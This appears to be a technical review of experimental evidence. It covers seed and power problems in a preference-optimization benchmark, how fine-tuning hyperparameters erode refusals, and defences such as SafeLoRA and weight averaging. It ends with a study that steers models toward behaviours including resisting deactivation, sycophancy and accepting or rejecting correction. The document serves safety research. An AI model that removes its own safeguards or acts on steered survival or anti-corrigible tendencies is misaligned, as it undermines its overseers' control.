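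The seed fault makes these p-values less certain. Li notes that it caused 12 of the 20 methods to end training with exactly the same loss under all five seeds. Yet the accuracy of every method varies between seeds. This is hard to explain if those 12 methods produced identical models under each seed, because Li's models always gave their most probable answer. It is therefore unclear how many of the 100 runs were independent.

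### What five seeds can detect

A test with few seeds will miss many real improvements. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference, and statisticians usually aim for 80%. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) estimated power by drawing thousands of artificial samples from normal distributions. With five runs per method and a significance threshold of 0.05, Welch's test detected a true difference of one standard deviation 27% of the time and a difference of two standard deviations 77% of the time.

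Plain DPO's standard deviation in the 20-method test was about 2.3 points. If the other methods varied as much, the test would have detected a real gain of 2.3 points only about one time in four, even without a correction. At the corrected threshold of 0.0026, an ordinary t-test with five runs per method would detect that gain about 3% of the time, and a gain of 4.5 points about 25% of the time.

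Li states that five seeds gave 80% power to detect a difference of one point, or 0.8 standard deviations, but the power at 0.8 standard deviations is only about 20% before correction, and reaching 80% takes about 26 seeds per method. One point is less than half of DPO's standard deviation in this test, so detecting it reliably would take about 80 seeds. The results are therefore evidence against a large advantage for most of the variants under these settings, but the test could have missed gains of one or two points.

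Researchers can work out how many seeds they need before starting. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running a small pilot, with ten seeds for example, to estimate the spread, then deciding the smallest improvement worth detecting. Colas and colleagues recommended at least 20 seeds for the pilot, because small samples tend to underestimate the spread. In Li's results, plain DPO at 1.5B had a standard deviation of 0.6 points in the three corrected runs and 2.3 points in the five-seed test. To detect a one-point difference, a researcher would choose ten seeds or fewer based on the first estimate and about 80 based on the second.

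### Whether size caused the reversal

Li attributes the reversal between 1.5B and 7B to model size. Several other things could have contributed, including the way the answers were scored.

Under the strict scoring used above, an answer counts only if the model gives the final number in the required format. Flexible scoring also accepts other formats. The 3B starting model scored 10.7% on the strict measure and 62.9% on the flexible one, which explains why it seems so much worse at mathematics than the 1.5B model. After supervised fine-tuning, the 3B model followed the format more often but got fewer problems right. Its strict score rose from 10.7% to about 18%, while its flexible score fell from 62.9% to 44.3%.

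The next table gives both scores at 1.5B and 7B. The 1.5B figures come from the original runs, before Li fixed the seeds.

| Method | 1.5B strict | 1.5B flexible | 7B strict | 7B flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.7 | 55.6 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

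On the flexible measure, SimPO drops from first to fourth at 7B, 4.0 points behind DPO and 0.7 ahead of supervised fine-tuning. Li acknowledges this and argues that the methods differ at 7B more in format than in reasoning. However, SimPO's flexible score may be too low. Flexible scoring commonly takes the last number in the answer, so a model that keeps writing after a correct result can lose the point. If an answer counted when either rule accepted it, SimPO would score at least 85.8% and DPO at least 85.0%. SimPO caught up with the other methods between 1.5B and 7B on both measures, but its first place depends on the scoring rule.

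The training method changed along with the model size. Li trained all the weights in the main runs up to 3B but used LoRA at 7B, which is also oxRL's default for models of that size. To check whether LoRA had caused the reversal, Li trained three algorithms at 3B with LoRA as well as with full fine-tuning, and concluded that size was responsible. The check is reasonable, because if LoRA alone lifted SimPO to the top, it should do so at 3B too. But Li did only one LoRA run per algorithm, at the size where strict scores are least informative. Li also lists no full fine-tuning runs at 7B, so the check cannot rule out that LoRA matters more in the larger model. *Best Practices for SimPO Algorithm*, from the training library Swift, warns that SimPO performed poorly with LoRA, the opposite of what Li saw at 7B, but gives no figures.

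LoRA also tends to need a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, but Li used 0.000001 for both. Lee and colleagues found that plain LoRA did best on a small Gemma model at about 0.0006, some 600 times Li's rate. Their model and batch size were different, so the best rate for Li's 7B runs could be well below 0.0006. Still, a rate that was too low might explain why supervised fine-tuning barely improved the 7B model.

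SimPO's own settings are a further problem. Li lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, while Meng and colleagues used β from 2.0 to 2.5. PyTorch's *SimPOLoss* defaults to β = 2.0 and γ = 0.5. Dividing the margin γ by β gives the target lead of the better answer over the worse one in average log-probability per token. With PyTorch's defaults the lead is 0.25, so the better answer's typical token must be 1.3 times as probable as the worse answer's. With Li's values the lead is 5, which makes the ratio 148. Training can hardly reach a 148-fold lead, so the loss keeps pushing the two answers apart and never levels off. Meng and colleagues had found that too large a margin made the answers worse.

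This could account for SimPO's poor results in the small models. The 7B model had the same β and γ, but LoRA and the low learning rate may have kept the weights from moving far enough to do damage. In that case, SimPO's rise would come from a badly chosen setting that did less harm at 7B. Li's explanation, that larger models respond differently to SimPO, is also possible. The 7B runs used one configuration per algorithm, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

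Li defends the lack of tuning in the 20-method test by saying that many practitioners use published defaults and that separate searches would need far more runs. Li also thinks tuning alone is unlikely to change the outcome, because no variant won. The number of runs is a fair reason. But Gorbatovski and colleagues gained 8.3 points for ASFT on another benchmark by adding and tuning β, which is twice ORPO's lead over DPO here. The argument about published defaults also does not apply to SimPO if it was run with the listed β of 0.1, which is not its published value. It probably was, since its mean in the 20-method test (38.2%) is almost the same as in the main comparison (38.7%). SimPO's result, the only significant one among the 19 comparisons, may therefore reflect an unsuitable setting.

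### What equal settings control for

At each model size, Li trained every offline algorithm with the same data, general training settings and software. A difference in results between two of these algorithms at the same size therefore cannot come from better data or a longer hyperparameter search.

Using the same settings for every method does not tune them equally well. A learning rate of 0.000001 may suit DPO but be too low for supervised fine-tuning, or suit full fine-tuning but be too low for LoRA. The same number can also mean different things in two losses. SimPO, unlike DPO, normalizes by length, so for answers of 100 tokens, a β of 0.1 in SimPO has the same scale as a β of 0.001 in DPO. Li used a β of 0.1 in DPO, which is 100 times larger.

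Resolving some of these doubts would take little compute. A SimPO run at 1.5B took 14 minutes on one GPU, so five seeds at β = 2 would take little more than an hour. At 7B, a LoRA run took about five and a half hours, and a few more runs at higher learning rates would show whether supervised fine-tuning really stops helping at that size.

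## Safety-preserving fine-tuning compared with well-tuned ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data, such as science questions, may make it refuse fewer harmful requests. Researchers have proposed many methods to prevent this. The value of these methods depends on how many refusals the model would still lose under ordinary fine-tuning with well-chosen hyperparameters. Estimates range from almost none to a large share, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in settings.

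### Early measurements

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models for one epoch on harmless datasets: Alpaca and Dolly, which are general collections of instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). The harmful-response rates below count only answers graded 5.

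| Model | Training data | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0 | 18.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 with the officially recommended learning rate of 0.00002 and batch size of 128. They then repeated the Alpaca training with a learning rate of 0.00005 and with batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally produced more harmful answers, possibly because the updates were larger and less stable. Training for more epochs did not necessarily make the model more harmful. The researchers could not run the same test on GPT-3.5 Turbo because OpenAI let users choose only the number of epochs.

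Both models are now several generations old, but the results still matter because they showed that the size of the problem depends on ordinary training settings. Evaluations of a safety method should therefore tune those settings in the baseline.

### What tuning alone achieved

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested how much of the damage better settings could avoid. They began with Llama-2-7B-Chat, trained on Dolly at a learning rate of 0.00002 with a batch size of 8 on each of two GPUs, or 16 in total. They attribute these settings to Qi and colleagues, but Qi and colleagues used a batch size of 128. The smaller batches mean about eight times as many updates per epoch, each based on a noisier gradient. Part of the later improvement may therefore come from correcting a poor starting point.

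For this model, Kim and colleagues tried batch sizes of 16, 64 and 256, and learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.00005. They also tried 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps of gradient accumulation, which combines the gradients of several batches before each update, much like using a larger batch. One epoch of Dolly takes about 900 updates at a batch size of 16 but only 56 at 256. To make up for slower learning, they trained some configurations for more epochs. They ran a similar search on Llama-3.2-1B with much lower learning rates, from 0.00000002 to 0.000002.

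The next table gives their results for Llama-2. The harmful-response rate is the share of 520 harmful prompts that the model answered without a recognized refusal phrase. GPT-4o also graded the answers from 1 to 5. Utility is a score from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a general test of how well a model follows instructions.

| Data | Training | Harmful-response rate (%) | Mean harm grade | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
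| Dolly | Ordinary, original settings | 15.96 | 1.594 | 4.46 |
| Dolly | Ordinary, best settings | 4.62 | 1.338 | 4.89 |
| Dolly | Safety examples mixed in | 4.81 | 1.421 | 4.30 |
| Dolly | Weight averaging | 2.70 | 1.024 | 4.33 |
| Alpaca | Ordinary, original settings | 18.46 | 1.634 | 4.98 |
| Alpaca | Ordinary, best settings | 8.08 | 1.340 | 4.67 |
| Alpaca | Safety examples mixed in | 9.81 | 1.552 | 4.97 |
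| Alpaca | Weight averaging | 3.08 | 1.052 | 5.38 |

On Dolly, better settings cut the number of harmful answers from 83 to 24. That is about as good as mixing in safety examples, a common defence that needs extra data. A paper that compared this defence only with the original settings would have reported an 11-point gain that disappears when the baseline is tuned.

The utility scores are too uncertain to distinguish the methods. Kim and colleagues give 4.46 for the ordinary Dolly model in one table and 3.88 in another, a gap larger than most differences between methods. They also do not name the winning configuration or say whether they chose it on a separate set of prompts, so the 4.62% is probably partly due to luck.

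Tuning lowered the share of harmless but complicated requests that the Dolly model handled acceptably from 80.5% to 74.8%. It also lowered the model's harmful-response rate on jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, but only from 57.5% to 48.9%.

### What keyword matching misses

The harmful-response rates are based on a crude rule that counts an answer as safe if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "I cannot", "illegal", "OpenAI" and "Hello!". A model could give full instructions for a crime, add that the crime is illegal, and still be counted as safe.

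The keyword rule can also count a safe answer as harmful. Kim and colleagues print a model's answer to a request for a guide to spreading fake news. The answer states that one can't do this and explains why checking facts matters. They present it as a success for their method, but the rule would count it as harmful because it contains none of the listed phrases. Such errors are more likely after fine-tuning because it changes how a model words its refusals.

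Tuning also improved safety as graded by GPT-4o, but by less than the keyword measure showed. On Dolly, the keyword rate fell by 71%, while the mean grade's distance above 1, the safest grade, fell by only 43%, from 0.594 to 0.338. Weight averaging's lead over tuning is much larger in the grades than in the keyword rates.

### Weight averaging

Kim and colleagues proposed weight averaging because they thought that a search over settings costs too much. Their method keeps a running average of the weights during training:

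average ← η × average + (1 − η) × current weights

The average starts at the original model's weights, and η sets how much of the old average each update keeps. The aim is to keep the model near those weights. Kim and colleagues found that adding random noise to the weights destroyed refusals before it did much harm to utility, which suggests that a fairly small change in the weights can make a model lose its refusals.

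Averaging beat the tuned baseline on both datasets. On Dolly, it gave 10 fewer harmful answers out of 520, a difference of about 1.7 standard errors, not counting variation between training runs. The differences were larger for other models on the same prompts. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 13.3% harmful answers with the tuned baseline and 3.1% with averaging, and a Phi-3 model gave 18.3% and 1.5%.

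But averaging also needs tuning. On Dolly, η = 0.01 gave 10.2% harmful answers, η = 0.25 gave 2.7%, and η = 0.4 gave none but reduced utility to 3.29. Under the formula, with η = 0.25, the original model's share of the average falls below one millionth after ten updates, so the average is almost identical to the current weights. If training instead continued from the average, each update would be a quarter smaller. Neither effect seems large enough to cut the rate from 16% to 2.7%, so Kim and colleagues probably ran a procedure that differed from the formula.

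### When caution costs accuracy

A low learning rate is less attractive if the model then fails to learn its task. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation. They used LoRA for one epoch, at learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002.

The higher learning rate damaged safety much more in all three models and on most tasks. It also generally gave better task accuracy, so a developer who tunes for accuracy alone will tend to choose the more harmful setting. Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier researchers may have underestimated the risk because they used low rates and models with strong initial safety. Mistral, which gave harmful answers to 65.5% of the prompts in one benchmark before fine-tuning, became substantially less safe at the lower rate too.

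This is good evidence of a trade-off within one epoch, but weaker evidence that low learning rates necessarily reduce accuracy, because the runs at the lower rate might have caught up if trained for longer. A rate of 0.00002 may also have been too low for LoRA.

*DataRx* mainly proposes a way to choose which safety examples to mix into the training data. For each candidate, the method compares the model's internal activations for the example's reference answer with those for the model's own answer. It prioritizes examples whose reference answer looks much more like a refusal than the model's own, because these should teach the model something it lacks. Safety examples made up about 1% of the training data.

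The paper's headline result is that this selection reduced Llama 3's average harmful-response rate from 59.2% to 13.7%. The 59.2% comes from adding randomly chosen examples from BeaverTails, a dataset in which some of the "safe" answers comply with the harmful request. Ordinary fine-tuning, with no safety examples, gave a rate of 20.2%, so the method improved on it by only 6.5 points. With examples from Aegis, a cleaner dataset, the rate was 7.5% with random selection and 4.3% with the new method.

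Zhang and colleagues ran all these comparisons at the higher learning rate. They did not compare their selection method with ordinary fine-tuning at a lower rate for more epochs, although the results of Kim and colleagues make that baseline necessary.

### A study that found little effect of settings

Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, based on 264 fine-tuned models. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion weights with four parameter-efficient methods: LoRA; IA³, which learns to scale some activations up or down; and Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning, which place learned artificial tokens before the user's prompt. They compared learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.001, and training for one epoch and for five.

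Neither setting had a consistent effect on safety. The training method and the original model mattered more. Across all the fine-tuned models, the share of safe answers fell by an average of 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

Before this analysis, Taraghi and colleagues removed 10 models that failed to produce valid output and 19 whose general usefulness had dropped sharply. This is reasonable, because little can be learned about safety from a model that can't hold a conversation. But the failures occurred mostly at high learning rates or with certain combinations of method and data, so the filter removed some of the runs in which the settings had the largest effect.

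They also tested settings specific to each method in a smaller experiment at the lower learning rate. The table shows the average change in the share of safe answers relative to the original models.

| Method | Setting varied | Change in safe answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Rank 4, 8, 16 | +4.9, +6.1, +7.1 |
| IA³ | Two choices of target layers | +1.0, +0.9 |
| Prompt-Tuning | 20, 50, 100 tokens | −6.3, −8.2, −13.2 |
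| P-Tuning | 20, 50, 100 tokens | −15.3, +2.3, +2.6 |

P-Tuning was the least safe of the four methods with 20 tokens, the setting in the main experiment, but with 50 tokens it was safer than both Prompt-Tuning and IA³. Taraghi and colleagues concluded that such settings change the size of the effects without reversing the broad pattern, though they warned against calling the settings irrelevant. LoRA stayed safer than the two prompt-based methods throughout, but P-Tuning and IA³ switched order. These differences are uncertain because there were only four original models, and no pairwise test between settings was significant.

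### Variation from trivial changes

Fine-tuning can weaken safety even with settings that look cautious. Fraser and colleagues, who found the nine-point gap between two seeds described earlier, used LoRA with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 64. Compliance with harmful requests still rose substantially for both of their open models, on both Dolly and Alpaca.

They also found that scores depend on temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. At a temperature of 0.7, the same fine-tuned model gave different scores across five runs of the benchmark. In response to one racist request, it rebuked the user in one run and wrote racist text in another. The fine-tuned Llama models complied more often on average at 0.7 than at 0, while Mistral showed no clear difference. The ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with a single Llama run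 could have found the opposite effect.

To separate the effect of the training data from that of the training process, Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions itself, then fine-tuned it on its own answers with the same settings. This damaged safety much less than training on the original answers. On the Dolly questions, the model was safer than the original after one epoch, but slightly less safe after more training. Most of the damage therefore came from what was new in the human-written or externally generated answers.

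Kim and colleagues found that the data had a similar effect. When they trained Llama-2 on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another harmless instruction dataset, the model gave no harmful answers by the keyword measure. With 50,000 examples, the rate was 0.19%. A safety method tested on ORCA would therefore have had almost no harmful answers to prevent.

### How these findings can all hold

The results disagree partly because the papers tested usefulness differently. Llama-2-7B-Chat could already follow general instructions before Kim and colleagues trained it, so a model that barely changed could keep both its refusals and its utility score. Zhang and colleagues tested accuracy on specific tasks, where the model had more to learn and keeping updates small could lower accuracy more. A low learning rate may therefore sacrifice very little usefulness when a developer wants a small change of style,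 but much more when the model needs to learn a new skill.

The same learning rate also has different effects in different methods. Kim and colleagues trained all the weights, for which 0.00002 is a standard rate, while Zhang and colleagues used the same value as the cautious option in their LoRA runs. Taraghi and colleagues used a rate of 0.001, which is five times the higher rate in *DataRx*, but in prompt-based methods it applies only to a few artificial tokens.

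If raising a hyperparameter makes one model safer and another less safe, the average effect may be close to zero even though the setting matters for both. Taraghi and colleagues found that results varied most for Mistral, where LoRA and IA³ often improved safety and P-Tuning caused the largest drops. They concluded that no setting had a consistent effect, but a setting could still have a large effect in particular cases.

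A developer can't tell from these studies alone how much a given fine-tuning job will reduce a model's safety. But each study supports tuning the hyperparameters of ordinary fine-tuning on the same model and data before crediting a safety method with a gain.

### How SafeLoRA works

SafeLoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, modifies a model after ordinary LoRA training. It needs no safety examples and no further training, but it does need two versions of the original model: an unaligned version, which has learned only to predict text, and the aligned chat version. The difference between their weights,

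d = aligned weights − unaligned weights

serves as an estimate of what safety training changed.

SafeLoRA then projects the fine-tuning update onto the space that this difference defines, which removes the part of the update outside that space. It uses the projected update only if its similarity to the original update is below a threshold, and otherwise keeps the original update.

Suppose a model had just two weights and safety training had changed only the first, so that d points along (1, 0). If fine-tuning changes the weights by (3, 4), the projected update is (3, 0). The cosine similarity between the original and projected updates is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, or 9/(5 × 3) = 0.6. SafeLoRA would therefore replace the original update with the projected one if the threshold were 0.7, but leave it unchanged if the threshold were 0.5.

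The example shows how the method can reduce accuracy. If the second weight held what the model had learned about its task, the projection would discard it. SafeLoRA also requires choosing a threshold, and a poor choice can make the method damage the model or have no effect.

### A comparison based on task accuracy

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) compared SafeLoRA with ordinary LoRA in a way closer to normal practice. They argued that safety comparisons should start from the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the best task accuracy, which is the one developers usually pick, rather than from arbitrary settings.

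The fine-tuned models were two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion weights, and two Qwen 3 models, with 4 and 8 billion. All five datasets except Alpaca have a standard measure of accuracy. The other four are GSM8K (school mathematics), Science10k (science questions with written reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage).

For each model and dataset, the researchers tried LoRA ranks of 16 and 64, applying LoRA either to two kinds of attention layer or to all linear layers. They saved each of these four configurations after each of five epochs, which gave 20 checkpoints. They kept the learning rate at 0.0002, a value the software library Unsloth recommends, so the baseline was only partly tuned.

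To measure safety, they combined 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources and had Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify unsafe content, judge the answers. They reported the most accurate checkpoint for both LoRA and SafeLoRA, and for SafeLoRA they also reported the checkpoint with the lowest harmful-response rate. Each cell below gives task accuracy, then the harmful-response rate, both in percent.

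| Model and task | Original model | LoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
| Llama-8B, Science10k | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 3.3 |
| Qwen-8B, Science10k | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |
| Qwen-4B, GSM8K | 57.7 / 27.0 | 72.8 / 8.5 | 79.1 / 6.9 | 78.1 / 6.6 |

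SafeLoRA works as intended for Llama-8B on GSM8K. Its most accurate checkpoint loses less than a point of accuracy and halves the harmful-response rate. The least harmful checkpoint lowers the rate by only another 0.7 points and loses almost all of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning.

On Science10k, whether SafeLoRA looks safer than LoRA for the same model depends on how checkpoints are selected. The least harmful SafeLoRA checkpoint appears slightly safer than LoRA, but the most accurate one is less accurate and more harmful than LoRA. For Qwen-8B on this task, LoRA is more accurate and less harmful than either SafeLoRA checkpoint.

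For Qwen-4B on GSM8K, by contrast, SafeLoRA did better on both measures. SafeLoRA's projection may have undone some overtraining. If so, a lower learning rate might have helped ordinary LoRA in the same way, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not vary the learning rate.

### Choosing the safest checkpoint by its reported score

The least harmful SafeLoRA checkpoint has an unfair advantage over the LoRA checkpoint. The researchers chose it from 20 by the same harm score they reported, but they chose the LoRA checkpoint by accuracy alone. They did not report LoRA's least harmful checkpoint.

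For Llama-8B on Science10k, SafeLoRA's apparent safety gain is 0.33 points, or about 6 of the 1,840 prompts. A harmful-response rate at this level has a standard error of about 0.43 points. If all 20 checkpoints were equally harmful and their errors were independent, the lowest score would on average be about 0.8 points below the true rate. Every checkpoint answered the same prompts, so the errors are partly shared and the effect of chance is probably smaller. A gain of 0.33 points is still too small to count as evidence for the method, particularly with a 6.3-point loss of accuracy.

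The checkpoint selection rule also changes the overall result. SafeLoRA's least harmful checkpoint had a lower harmful-response rate than LoRA in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task. When both methods used their most accurate checkpoint, SafeLoRA's rate was lower in 11, including one where the difference was only 0.02 points.

Qwen-8B on Science10k is the exception among the 16, where the best of 20 SafeLoRA checkpoints still had a higher harm score than a LoRA checkpoint selected without regard to safety. The selection favoured SafeLoRA, so this result is stronger evidence against it than the same result from an equal comparison would have been.

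The results for LoRA itself suggest that ordinary fine-tuning did little damage to safety here. On GSM8K and Science10k, the most accurate LoRA checkpoint was never as much as two points more harmful than the original model, and in four of the eight cases it was less harmful. Yet Zhang and colleagues, who used the same learning rate and judge, found a harmful-response rate of 31% after training Llama 3 8B on GSM8K.

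Training time may explain some of this difference. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety usually worsened in the first one or two epochs and then recovered, while accuracy kept rising. Zhang and colleagues stopped after one epoch. They also set LoRA's scaling factor α/r to 2, compared with 1 in the other study, which doubles the contribution of the same adapter weights. The model versions and harmful prompts differed too, so the cause remains uncertain.

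Fraser and colleagues had found no such recovery with further training. Their benchmark measures compliance, or whether the model helps with a request, whereas Llama Guard detects harmful content in the answer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both measures to Llama-1B trained on Alpaca. Harmfulness fell from the first epoch to the fifth, while compliance rose overall. Both groups may be right, because a model can become more willing to respond while its answers become less harmful.

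The choice of prompts can also change the conclusion. After training on GSM8K, Llama-8B was much safer than the original model on one of the four prompt sets and less safe on another.

### Incoherent answers that the judge called harmful

Training on ARC and BoolQ taught some models to answer almost everything with a single letter or word. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked one such model for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, it replied "FALSE". Llama Guard marked this answer as unsafe, although it gives no help with the crime.

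The resulting errors can be large. After LoRA training on ARC, Qwen-4B had a harmful-response rate of 48.7%, compared with 5.7% for SafeLoRA's most accurate checkpoint. Many of the LoRA answers counted as harmful were single characters, so SafeLoRA's main benefit may have been that the model still wrote sentences, rather than a 43-point gain in safety. This matters to a developer who wants a usable chatbot, but it should be counted as a capability benefit.

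Keyword matching would make the same mistake, since a single letter contains no refusal phrase. Other judges might count a meaningless answer as a refusal, which would make a broken model look very safe. To catch such cases, Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity, which shows how poorly another language model (they used GPT-2) predicts a text. Incoherent text tends to have high perplexity. Reading a sample of the answers is another simple check, and is how they found the problem.

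Excluding ARC and BoolQ for this reason leaves eight combinations. SafeLoRA's most accurate checkpoint was safer than LoRA's in six of them. It was also at least as accurate in three of those six, all with Qwen models. SafeLoRA therefore seems to help in some cases, but a developer would need to test it on their own model and task.

### A newer method's claim to robustness

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, criticized SafeLoRA for discarding parts of the update after training, which can disrupt what the layers have learned together. Their method uses the same difference d, but applies a penalty during training:

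loss = task loss + λ × (size of the part of the update outside the safety direction)²

In the two-weight example, an update of (3, 4) would incur a penalty of 16λ. The model can still learn something outside the safety direction if the improvement on the task outweighs the penalty. The coefficient λ, which scales the penalty, is another hyperparameter.

Yang and colleagues present AsFT as robust, reporting that it had the lowest harm score and the highest accuracy among the methods they compared, for training sets of 500 to 2,500 examples. In these sets, 10% of the examples were deliberately harmful, which is a harder test than harmless data. Yang and colleagues also analysed different learning rates and values of λ.

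A safety-preserving method that works across many settings would be valuable because it would need less hyperparameter search. But showing that it is more robust than the baselines requires testing the baselines across the same range of settings. Results across different dataset sizes don't settle this, since the main comparisons kept the learning rate at 0.00005, the LoRA rank at 8 and the training time at ten epochs. Ordinary LoRA might do better with a lower learning rate or fewer epochs, and SafeLoRA might do better with a different threshold.

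On harmless data, this configuration left little room for improvement. Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harm score of 2.4% and an accuracy of 82.9% after ordinary LoRA training, compared with 1.6% and 83.0% with AsFT. SafeLoRA had the same scores as ordinary training, as expected if no update fell below SafeLoRA's threshold. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, SafeLoRA lowered Llama-1B's accuracy on Science10k by at least eight points.

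## Choosing the layer and strength of a steering vector

A single try at steering takes little compute, but the search can still be large because the best layer and strength differ between behaviours and between models. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal et al., 2026) tested a shortcut that picks promising layers using only the data used to build the vector.

### Building and applying the vector

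The most common way to compute a steering vector is difference-in-means. It starts with pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. For short-sightedness, one prompt offers $1 for a correct quiz answer now or $2 for a correct answer in a week, and the response that shows the behaviour is "now".

The model reads the prompt with each of the two responses, and the researcher records the activation at a chosen layer, in this case at the letter of the chosen option. Averaging the differences over all N pairs gives the vector:

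v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Here aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the activations for pair i with and without the behaviour. Steering adds s × v to the activation at that layer, and a negative strength s steers away from the behaviour.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and averaged (3, 1) with the behaviour and (1, 1) without it. The steering vector would be the difference between these averages, (2, 0). A strength of 1 would move an activation from (1, 1) to (3, 1). A strength of 10 would move it to (21, 1), probably far outside the range that the later layers normally receive.

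Every layer has its own activations and therefore its own vector. Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, found that steering usually worked best in the middle layers. They suggest that the early layers are still processing the question and the last ones are choosing the answer letter. The best middle layer varies between models. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, got the best results for honesty at layer 26 of 80 in a Llama model and layer 32 of 64 in a Qwen model, so neither the layer number nor the relative depth carried over.

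Strengths do not carry over between models or methods either. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) chose a strength of 1 for difference-in-means on an 8B Llama model, 2 on a 7B Qwen model and 4 on a 3B Llama model. When they took the vector from a trained classifier instead, they chose 3, 0.5 and 1 for the same models.

### An index of separation

The shortcut rests on an index called d′, which measures how far apart the two groups of activations lie along the steering vector. To calculate it, the researcher first gives each activation a a position on the line through the two averages:

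κ(a) = 2 (a − μ) · v / |v|²

The point μ is midway between the averages. With this scaling, the average activation without the behaviour is at −1 and the average with it is at +1. The index is the distance between the two averages divided by the typical spread around them:

d′ = |mean(κ⁺) − mean(κ⁻)| / √[ ½ (var(κ⁺) + var(κ⁻)) ]

The numerator is always 2, so d′ depends only on the spread. A standard deviation of 1 in both groups gives d′ = 2, and 0.4 gives d′ = 5. If both groups follow normal distributions, about 16% of activations are on the wrong side of the midpoint at d′ = 2 but only 0.6% at d′ = 5.

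Steering adds the same vector to every activation, which raises κ by 2s. If the groups are tight, one shift can move nearly all the activations that lack the behaviour past the midpoint. If the groups are wide and overlap, the same shift is too weak for some activations and too strong for others.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues applied this index to steering in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). The behaviours that responded best had well-separated groups, while the groups for the least responsive behaviours overlapped. Braun confirmed the pattern on 36 datasets in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) and found that fewer examples moved in the wrong direction when d′ was higher. Both works used d′ to predict which behaviours can be steered, while Hundia and colleagues used it to choose the layer. They calculated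 d′ at every layer from activations they had already recorded, so they could rank the layers without any steered runs.

### Results on multiple-choice questions

Hundia and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B on five behaviours:

- myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward now)
- corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown)
- hallucination (inventing facts)
- survival instinct (resisting deactivation)
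- sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts)

Each behaviour had 300 pairs for building the vector, 50 validation questions and 50 test questions. The full search covered layers 10 to 31 and strengths of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, which took 22 × 5 = 110 steered runs for each model and behaviour. Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ took 5 runs, and trying the top three layers took 15. All three searches used the validation questions to choose the final configuration.

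The next table averages the test results over the three models. All the strengths were positive, so the scores are the percentage of answers that showed the behaviour, whether or not a developer would want it.

| Behaviour | Highest d′ | Unsteered | Top layer | Best of top three | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward | 7.6–10.0 | 42 | 91 | 93 | 97 |
| Corrigibility | 5.0–6.0 | 54 | 87 | 89 | 94 |
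| Hallucination | 5.0–6.0 | 32 | 56 | 69 | 81 |
| Survival instinct | 1.7–1.9 | 54 | 79 | 79 | 81 |
| Sycophancy | 2.0–2.5 | 67 | 77 | 78 | 80 |
| All five | – | 50 | 78 | 82 | 86 |

Across the 15 combinations of model and behaviour, Hundia and colleagues found that the shortcut recovered a median of 83% of the full search's gain with the top layer and 97% with the top three. Even with the top three, it recovered 75% or less in five of the 15 cases. Based on the averages in the table, the top layer recovered 78% of the total gain and the top three recovered 88%.

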